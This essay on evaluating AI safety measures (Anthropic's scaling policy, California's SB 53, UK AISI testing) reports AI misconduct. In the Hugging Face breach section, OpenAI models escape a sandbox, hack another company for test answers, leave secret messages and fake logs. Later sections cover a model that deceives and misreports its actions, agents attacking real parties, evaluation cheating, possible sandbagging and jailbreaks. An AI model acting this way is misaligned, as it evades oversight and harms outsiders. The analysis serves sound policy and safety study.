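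Some critics are angrier about the impression Anthropic gave than about the change itself. One recalls more than a dozen conversations in which employees told him the policy was a binding commitment. An Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0 has conceded that much of the original text, and many of his colleagues' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments seem far more rigid than they turned out to be. Critics say people chose jobs and political positions partly on that understanding. If so, the old policy had effects outside Karnofsky's three goals, and some of them may have been harmful.

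Karnofsky replies that the policy worked because missing a published goal would embarrass the company and annoy its leaders, not because the policy was unbreakable. He says this pressure was enough to get the classifiers built. He thinks ambitious but achievable goals will push people harder than goals they privately consider impossible. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but changed their minds after reading it more closely. They note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and they had never thought it likely to pause. They prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a commitment it will not keep, though they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open in return.

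It is not yet clear whether the new goals can have the same effect. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two of them by launching several ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both are outputs, at the easy end of the results chain. Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July.

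Anthropic has also made sacrifices that no version of the policy clearly required. In October 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a critic who had listed version 3.0 among the company's failings. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei cited very aggressive filtering of biological content, the delayed release of a model called Mythos and the clash with the Pentagon. The filtering fits Karnofsky's account of what the policy achieved. The Pentagon dispute is better evidence about the company's leaders than about its scaling policy.

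### The verdict in late 2025 and in March 2026

An evaluation with a two-year deadline would have been due in the autumn of 2025, and it would probably have been favourable. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks. Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without being sure that its model had crossed the threshold for them, so it had put at least part of its policy into practice. That October, METR reviewed a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. METR had access to an unredacted copy and to a draft of the company's internal criticism of the report.

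A careful evaluator would also have warned that ASL-4 was still largely undefined, that the escape clause had widened, and that Anthropic had narrowed its security standard in the same month it put the standard into effect. The most important fact, though, was that Karnofsky had been pushing since February 2025 to drop the commitment behind much of the policy's reputation, and only people inside the company or close to it could have known how far he had got.

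By March 2026 the number of companies with frameworks was still twelve, because Anthropic had rewritten its policy rather than withdrawn it, so a count of adopters would have shown no change. An evaluator who read the documents would have withdrawn the credit for pausing and for security against states, which Anthropic had said it would do later. The evaluator would have kept the credit for what people had already done, which included the classifiers, some of the security work and the example that the policies set for lawmakers.

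The more likely an evaluator had thought it that Anthropic would keep its word, the further their overall verdict would have fallen. Williams and Freund had expected little from the pause commitment, so their verdict would have changed little when Anthropic dropped it. An evaluator who had treated the commitment as the policy's main benefit would have had to reverse their verdict almost completely. All of them would still have given Anthropic full marks for its classifiers, because the company did not disclose the eleven-month gap until August.

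## Does passing a law count as success?

A law is harder to undo than a policy like Anthropic's and also binds companies that never volunteered, so campaigners tend to see a new statute as about the best result they can get in two years. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is a good test of that view. It took effect just under a year after it was introduced, and about six months later some AI models did roughly what the bill's supporters had warned about.

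### From veto to law

SB 53 was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at regulating frontier AI developers. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required them to determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, to have an outside firm audit them every year, and to have a way to shut their models down. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", and OpenAI's leaders also opposed it. Newsom vetoed it in late September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he argued that a bill covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

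After SB 1047 failed, Wiener introduced a narrower bill that left out the audits and the shutdown requirement and relied mainly on making companies disclose what they were doing. A funder of the SB 1047 campaign who made a final assessment in autumn 2024 would have recorded a total failure, which would have been too harsh.

SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025, passed the Senate on 28 May and passed the Assembly on 12 September, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The Senate accepted the final text a day later by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, and its duties began on 1 January 2026. From January 2027 the state must produce a yearly anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

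These dates fit badly with a two-year evaluation. An evaluation two years after the veto would have been due in September 2026, with no official figures on incidents. One two years after the introduction of SB 53 is due in the first week of January 2027, just as the state starts to report what it has received. SB 53 also became law quickly for a bill of this kind.

### What developers must do

The statute, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide that a model has dangerous capabilities, how they protect model weights and how they use outside assessors. With each new frontier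 model, they must publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment of the models they use internally, normally every three months.

All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report, makes a materially false statement about its risks or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The maximum for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of any large developer's revenue from the previous year.

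SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, though mainly employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Companies may not punish them for telling the authorities about a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for complaints and update them monthly on what the company has done about each one.

According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, the bill sets no particular standards for any of these disclosures. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, and a company with an undemanding framework can comply by following it. A developer could lawfully drop a promise to pause, as long as it published the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

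Critics also doubted that anyone would notice a violation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law gave the state no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

### The breach at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data, disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that the intruder was a group of its own models. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test's answers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion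 itself, before OpenAI had connected it to the test.

California's legislators had cited this sort of event as a reason for SB 53. In the statute's opening findings, they listed AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers and called timely incident reports essential for keeping the authorities informed of emerging risks. But at an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. In Mission Local's account, neither of them specified which part of the definition the breach failed to meet.

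The statute defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and it is possible to check the breach against each.

| Kind of incident | Does the breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them, "that results in death or bodily injury" | No. The models were after test answers, and there were no reports of injuries |
| Actual harm from a catastrophic risk: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | No. Nobody has reported harm on that scale |
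| Loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury" | Only in part. OpenAI lost control, but there were no reports of injuries |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably |

The words "causing death or bodily injury" were the main reason OpenAI did not have to report the breach. If the clause had ended after "loss of control of a frontier model", OpenAI would have had to report it.

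Deception is the harder case. According to Mission Local, an independent report by METR found that the models had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer. The law excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether the models would deceive their developer, so on a literal reading the exclusion does not apply, although KQED says that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

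The remaining question is whether the incident materially increased catastrophic risk. The state could reasonably say that stealing test answers from one company did not make 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage materially more likely. But the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes disasters that begin with a model carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision or evading its developer's control. These models had just done both, which is about as clear a warning as anyone could expect before a catastrophe. OpenAI had at least an arguable duty to report, but the state took the narrower view.

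The state would have learned little even from a report. The form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The public could not have obtained it, because SB 53 exempts such reports from California's public records law. OpenAI's voluntary account already gave more information than this form would have. The reporting duty would have been more useful for an incident that no outside victim had noticed. KQED points out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how often such incidents have happened.

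Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide what outsiders may look at. OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, but it gave METR and another research group, Redwood Research, access only to activity from 26 June to 13 July. At OpenAI's request, the researchers agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. A regulator with a legal right to the records would not have had to accept those terms.

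### A lawsuit under older laws

California Attorney General Rob Bonta eventually sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, not SB 53. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, one claim is that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models. That claim falls under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other claim is that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

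Parts of the complaint resemble an SB 53 case. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and made misleading statements about safety. SB 53 penalises the first if the policy is the company's published framework, and the second if the statements concern catastrophic risk. He may have relied on the older laws because of their remedies. For violations like these, SB 53 provides only a fine, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The fines he is seeking are much smaller than SB 53's maximum, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. With two named defendants, he would need to prove 200 violations against each to match one maximum penalty under SB 53.

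OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

This suit may not count as evidence that SB 53 worked, because Bonta could probably have filed most of it without the law. It would count if some of the promises he says OpenAI broke came from documents that SB 53 forced the company to publish.

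The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that four months after the breach, Bonta's office still did not know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. The complaint says the company responded to subpoenas mostly with already public material and redacted messages, while admitting to more than 80 losses of control during testing. If the state's allegations are accurate, investigators with subpoenas struggled to get the kind of information that legislators had hoped companies would routinely send in.

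### Did SB 53 fail?

The strongest case against SB 53 comes from comparing it with SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He is probably right, because that bill would have required companies to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of mass casualties or similar harm, even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the breach "demonstrably" increased that risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI went further, saying SB 1047 would have let the state begin mandatory audits and make companies do more to guard against losses of control. Audits might have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment, but nobody can know whether they would have.

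Wiener's view seems to have changed over the summer. In July he told KQED that SB 53 was still strong, and described it as a meaningful bill that the governor would sign. This is a fair defence. SB 1047 was not going to become law in 2024 over Newsom's veto, so a campaigner in 2025 was choosing between SB 53 and quite possibly no law.

Supporters of SB 53 can point to the legal duties it places on frontier developers to publish frameworks, explain changes to them and tell the truth about whether they follow them. It is less clear how much of this is new. Twelve companies had published frameworks before the duties began, and the statute's own findings describe publication as an existing industry practice among major developers. At most, SB 53 made the remaining developers publish and made it harder for the others to stop. The legal duty to comply was a bigger change, because previously a company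 that broke its framework risked only embarrassment.

Whistleblower protection is harder to judge. Legal protection has some value even if nobody uses it, since managers may behave better when they know staff can report them safely. The Attorney General must publish anonymised information on whistleblower reports from January 2027, but a low number of reports could mean either that there was little to report or that employees did not trust the process.

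The best evidence for SB 53's influence is probably its spread to other states. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* records that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states when he signed it, so its backers named this goal before they knew the result. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, followed in 2025 and Illinois's SB 315 in 2026. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes New York's law as building on California's, but New York's legislature had passed a first version in June 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53. Illinois went further than California by requiring outside safety auditors, which Wiener had given up. An evaluator would want to know whether the two states also copied California's definition of an incident, because they would have copied any gaps in it too.

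*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, suggests another way to judge SB 53, by the evidence it generates for later policy. The report argues that lawmakers who regulate AI too early may be stuck with bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by having companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check what the companies say. Brookings, another think tank, similarly describes disclosure as a way to build the information that future AI policy will need. Some contributors to the Carnegie report have an interest in how the law turns out, since one writer has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic and an adviser to OpenAI.

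Their account of what the law is for is persuasive, and it gives SB 53 a more lenient standard than preventing accidents. But the breach looks worse by this standard. It was one of the first publicly known cases of AI models attacking another company on their own, and California's system for collecting evidence about such events collected none from OpenAI's incident reporting. The evidence came from the victim, OpenAI's voluntary disclosures and researchers working under OpenAI's conditions. The confidential summaries of internal risks might have contained a warning, but outsiders cannot check. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

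The breach may have prompted political action that SB 53's reporting system had not. On 9 September Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set standards for independent AI auditors. They do not require any developer to hire one, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, and compulsory registration of auditors was not due to begin until 2029. Nine days later he ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year and asked a group of experts how to strengthen the existing laws. In the order he also raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier developers and creating a kill switch that the government could verify. By then even OpenAI wanted a stronger SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

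SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years before, included both outside checks and a kill switch. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by "very roughly" two years, and the governor's September order makes that estimate look reasonable. On the evidence so far, a funder who backed SB 53 should take credit for a new legal duty and some influence on other states, but not yet for the incident reporting.

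### The European Union's version

The European Union's AI Act is broader. Since August 2025 it has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Under the code, companies must make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days, even if no one is injured. It is less clear whether they must report an accident during internal testing, because the Act mainly covers models that companies have put on the European market.

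The Act's duties also began before they could be enforced. Under its timetable, the European Commission could fine these companies only from 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began and a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which would threaten a large developer far more than California's $1 million. But on that timetable the power is only four months old in early December 2026, and the size of a possible fine is not evidence that companies are complying.

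### What to record at each stage

"The law passed" can therefore mean very different things for safety, and an evaluator should record each stage separately.

| Stage | SB 53 | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 7 January 2025 | The text, and examples of incidents the sponsors want it to cover |
| Passed | 13 September 2025, signed 29 September | What legislators removed or weakened, and at whose request |
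| In force | 1 January 2026 | Which companies and models it covers, and when penalties become possible |
| Complied with | Disputed | Which documents exist, whether companies follow them, and who has checked |
| Enforced | The November 2026 suit cites other laws | Investigations, suits and penalties, and the law behind each |

The examples in the first row take little effort to collect and would have been useful here. In 2025 someone could have written down half a dozen plausible accidents, including one in which a model escapes from a test and hacks a stranger without injuring anyone, and compared them with the final definition. They would have seen the problem with "causing death or bodily injury" in an afternoon, while legislators could still change the wording.

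Compliance takes the most work to assess because the companies hold most of the evidence. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An evaluator should record an accusation like this as disputed and note who could settle it.

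A lack of fines is also hard to interpret, since companies may be obeying the law or nobody may be checking. The first incident summary will have a similar problem because it will cover only incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed under SB 53's definition. It could show few incidents and omit the one involving Hugging Face.

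## What does running safety evaluations achieve?

The breach at Hugging Face began with a safety evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Organisations can easily report how many tests they have run, but a programme can run many tests without changing any decisions. A funder should also ask how many problems the tests found, how many of those the developers fixed, and whether anyone made a different decision because of a result.

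The UK government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to test frontier models, and enough of its record is public to examine each of these questions separately. It had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) by Adam Beaumont, its director at the time.

### From tests to fixes

The number of models doesn't show how much testing AISI did. One of its July 2026 exercises put seven models through 122 runs. Anthropic's review of its own cybersecurity tests that summer covered more than 141,000 runs, according to The Indian Express. Anyone with spare computers can increase the number of runs by a thousand over a weekend.

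The number of problems found also depends on what counts as a problem. Beaumont reports that tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, and that an exercise with the company Gray Swan identified 62,000, so "vulnerability" evidently meant very different things in the two cases.

An evaluation that finds two vulnerabilities can achieve more than one that finds thousands. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers. After more work, its testers developed an attack that succeeded about half the time and could have let a skilled attacker impersonate the user on other websites.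 OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning of the attack. This is about as much evidence as a funder could ask for, since OpenAI's account identifies the flaws, who found them, the harm they could have caused and how long the fix took.

The record of AISI's work with OpenAI is vaguer. Between May and August 2025, AISI sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI says that some led to changes in its products, some to better enforcement of its policies and some to further training of its classifiers. It doesn't say how many reports led to each kind of change, or whether any led to none.

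Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) similarly lists kinds of weakness without counting them. It reports that government testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, and that Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness behind it instead of just patching it. A count of repaired faults would give that restructuring the same weight as a small correction.

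Both companies published these accounts on the same day in September 2025, and both had an interest in presenting the work as a success. AISI welcomed the accounts in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, but the post refers readers to the companies' websites for details. OpenAI also reports AISI's view that the full set of safeguards became substantially stronger over those months. AISI's view is useful because its testers had tried to break the system repeatedly as OpenAI changed it, so they could notice whether it was getting harder.

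### Forty times harder to defeat

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measured this kind of progress by comparing two leading models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the second's, roughly a 40-fold increase. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described this as an improvement "between model generations", but did not mention that the result concerned biological misuse or that it came from only two models.

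The underlying report describes more uneven progress. Biological misuse is one of the risks that companies defend against most heavily, and AISI found much less progress elsewhere. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent models, and AISI eventually got past the safeguards on every system it tested. Models with public weights were especially hard to protect.

Part of the 40-fold gap also comes from how weak the first model was. AISI's experts got past it with a publicly known vulnerability but had to develop a new attack for the second. A company can add a lot of time on this measure by fixing a known vulnerability. That is still worth doing, but the next 40-fold increase may be much harder.

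More encouragingly for a funder, safeguards don't seem to improve just because models do. AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (an R² of 0.097, meaning ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). It concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into its defences. If so, an intervention could make a difference. But the same improvement can be credited to several interventions. AISI credits the progress partly to new safeguards such as Anthropic's classifiers. Karnofsky credits those classifiers largely to the responsible scaling policy, and AISI itself helped to test them.

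These results don't measure how much harm was prevented, which depends on how many people try to get help with biological weapons, how long they persist, and whether the answers would be useful to them. AISI points out that a model's willingness to answer may not indicate risk, because the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to follow. If most would-be attackers give up within an hour, the second model would stop nearly all of them, while the first would stop few who knew where to look for a way past its defences. A group prepared to work for a month might get past both models' defences, or use a model with weaker ones.

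The extra hours may also give a company more time to notice an attacker. According to OpenAI, by the end of AISI's testing in 2025, anyone developing a successful attack on OpenAI's safeguards would have set off many warnings and probably been banned. AISI's testers could continue because OpenAI had turned off the bans for them.

AISI's later results make the 40-fold figure harder to extrapolate. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that could defeat the best-defended systems, which makes hours of expert effort a less useful unit. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month AISI found that, in simulations without a human attacker, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models. A model can therefore become harder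 for people to misuse while becoming more likely to misbehave on its own.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This is the clearest public case of a safety evaluation changing a major decision. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

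The model was better in some ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less likely to stop before finishing a job. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between an agent that pushes through obstacles and one that stays within its limits. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, and it announced the decision not to launch it shortly before its annual developer conference. The decision therefore probably hurt the company's business, as did Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demand.

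Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI shelved its newest model, because the company acknowledged the decision publicly (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*), and a named official explained it. But the news reports don't say what the model scored, what score it needed, or whether OpenAI set that bar before seeing the results. Jain's phrase, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", suggests that the decision could have gone the other way.

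The test results may not have been the only reason OpenAI shelved the model. The company was already under scrutiny over the Hugging Face breach, and it had recently paused some of its work after another agent got through a gap in its network restrictions. Its chief executive had called for slower AI development earlier that month. Under that pressure, a company might shelve a model it would have released in a quieter year. But it would be odd for a company to announce that its newest model deceives people more if that weren't true. OpenAI probably shelved the model because of the test results, and recent events made it more willing to do so.

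The decision also doesn't yet show that users got a safer model. OpenAI said it would look for the cause of the problem and keep refining the underlying model. To judge the benefit, outsiders would need results from the same tests for both GPT-6.1 Astra and whatever OpenAI released in its place.

Tests had already had a less dramatic effect on GPT-6 Astra, changing the timing and terms of its release but not preventing it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Less than four weeks later, it concluded that the model did reach the critical level and announced the release. According to Axios' *"Welcome to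 the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and OpenAI restricted the model's most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

In both cases OpenAI was free to ignore the results. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company a fair bit of credit but argues that a private business should not decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. A funder who supports better testing has the same worry, because the benefit lasts only as long as the company keeps choosing to act on the results.

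### Do the published results support the safety claims?

Developers much more often cite their tests as a reason to release a model. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, June 2025) argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to explain why their results would show that a model was safe.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each reported safety evaluation results without some of the information needed to interpret them. OpenAI's o3 did well on one of its four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. The company concluded that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices make known biological threats, but did not say what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them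 to human scores. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons, but mostly did not explain what those thresholds meant.

Stein-Perlman's other main complaint is that companies often fail to get the best performance out of a model, so they underestimate what users could do with it. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with a better set-up, the score on one set rose from 5 percent to 100 percent. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it gave the model several attempts. Stein-Perlman admits he cherry-picked such examples, and that Meta's model turned out not to be dangerous. But Meta was still wrong to treat a badly run test as proof that the model lacked the ability.

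Later publications have only partly answered these complaints. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025) compared recent model reports with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, and still found areas where companies disclosed little. Outside checking has improved at Anthropic, where METR has reviewed unredacted risk reports and sometimes disagreed with them. OpenAI also responded better with GPT-6 Astra. When it could not rule out a dangerous ability, it tightened security without waiting to settle the question.

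That approach doesn't require a company to prove that a model is harmless, but the company must show that its safeguards work and that the model behaves well. A post on Redwood Research's blog argues that the evidence for good behaviour is weaker than it looks, because models can probably tell when they are being tested and might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. AISI looked for this in more than 2,700 records of its own tests and reported in 2025 that it had found no model reasoning openly about underperforming, though it warned that its monitoring could have missed some cases. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in every one of its hacking evaluations. A score can therefore be too high because the model cheated or too low because it held back, and readers can't tell which from a published percentage.

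### When the test causes the incident

Safety testing can itself put people at risk, which a count of completed tests does not show. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in a hacking test had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert. It found 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

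AISI found no resulting real-world harm but concedes that several cases came close. In the most serious one, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The reviewer rejected the change, but AISI had depended on the vigilance of someone who had not agreed to take part in its test.

AISI's own choices contributed. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, both common practice when measuring the limits of a model's abilities. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reassess it soon enough. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to infer that it could not finish the task the intended way. AISI also did not monitor the agents as they worked, so it learned of the activity from general security checks after it had begun.

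The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that identifying new behaviour like this was exactly what the government had set AISI up to do. He is partly right, because AISI disclosed its own failings in unusual detail and by September was studying the same kind of behaviour in simulations, where catching the agent does not depend on a stranger. But AISI had not designed the July test to find this behaviour. Any account of AISI's record that credits it with finding the problem should also include the risk it created.

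The figures do not establish a rate of misconduct. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs involved unauthorised actions, but the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents used accounts and materials it had left behind. Anthropic's review of its 141,000 runs found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The tests and their set-ups differed too much for these numbers to show which tester was more careful.

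AISI has promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended. Communication could also be faster, as OpenAI says it heard about the incident from AISI on 3 August, six days after the alert.

### Access by permission

AISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees, which was a problem from the start. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a 2024 parliamentary committee report, which found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for the pre-release testing that was meant to be a focus of its work.

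AISI's access to new models was in doubt again in autumn 2026. In a letter published in September, AISI said that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. AISI had a particular reason to want to test this model because it was a newer version of the one behind most of the July incident. News reports that month also said that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that AISI can still find faults in a model after its release, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch.

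AISI could test more models every year and still miss the most important one. Narayan said in October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though The Indian Express noted that the announcement did not list them all. Narayan was confident that AISI would be able to test the newest systems, but he acknowledged that a country relying on other people's technology could not assume such arrangements were permanent.

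In November the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science published *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*. It identified ten weaknesses in the UK's protections, according to a summary by SCL, a British society for technology law. Several concern testing. The government has no legal power to demand access to models, nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims, and developers face too few controls on how they train, test and contain their systems. Developers told the committee they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that they use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

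The committee had also struggled to question AISI. In September its chair, Byrne, complained in the letter *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026) that AISI had left a July meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when members would be away.

The committee praised AISI's expertise but recommended giving the missing powers to a separate regulator, which could require independent checks, pause dangerous training or testing, and delay or forbid a release. AISI would supply technical evidence. The committee called for a bill in the next parliamentary session. Without such a law, a developer can release a model even after AISI finds a serious fault in it.

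## Can averted incidents be counted?

Companies adopt safety policies, legislators pass laws and institutes run tests largely to prevent incidents. Nobody can list the incidents these measures prevented, though such a list would be the most direct evidence that they worked. An evaluator instead has to count the incidents that did happen, which is itself harder than it sounds, and estimate how many would have happened without the measures.

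### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer puts an AI agent through 1,000 tests without an incident. If every test has the same chance *p* of an incident, and no test affects another, the chance of 1,000 clean tests is (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.3 percent. The developer can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, only that the incident rate is below about 0.3 percent.

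Under the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on an event's rate is about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials in which it never occurs. (The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.) To show that incidents happen less than once in a million runs, the developer would need about three million runs without an incident.

For a catastrophe that could happen only once, each year is a trial, so a two-year evaluation has two trials. The shortcut is too rough for so few, and the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 78 percent a year, which is too high to be useful. A funder could instead ask how much two years without a catastrophe should change their mind about a project. Suppose they think it equally likely that the project left the yearly risk at 2 percent or cut it to 1 percent. The chance of two years without a catastrophe was 96 percent in the first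 case and 98 percent in the second, so the funder should raise the probability that the project worked from 50 percent to about 50.5 percent.

### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

The rule of three also assumes that someone would have noticed any incident. In early July 2026, Anthropic knew of no case in which its models had broken into a real organisation's systems during a test. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three such cases.

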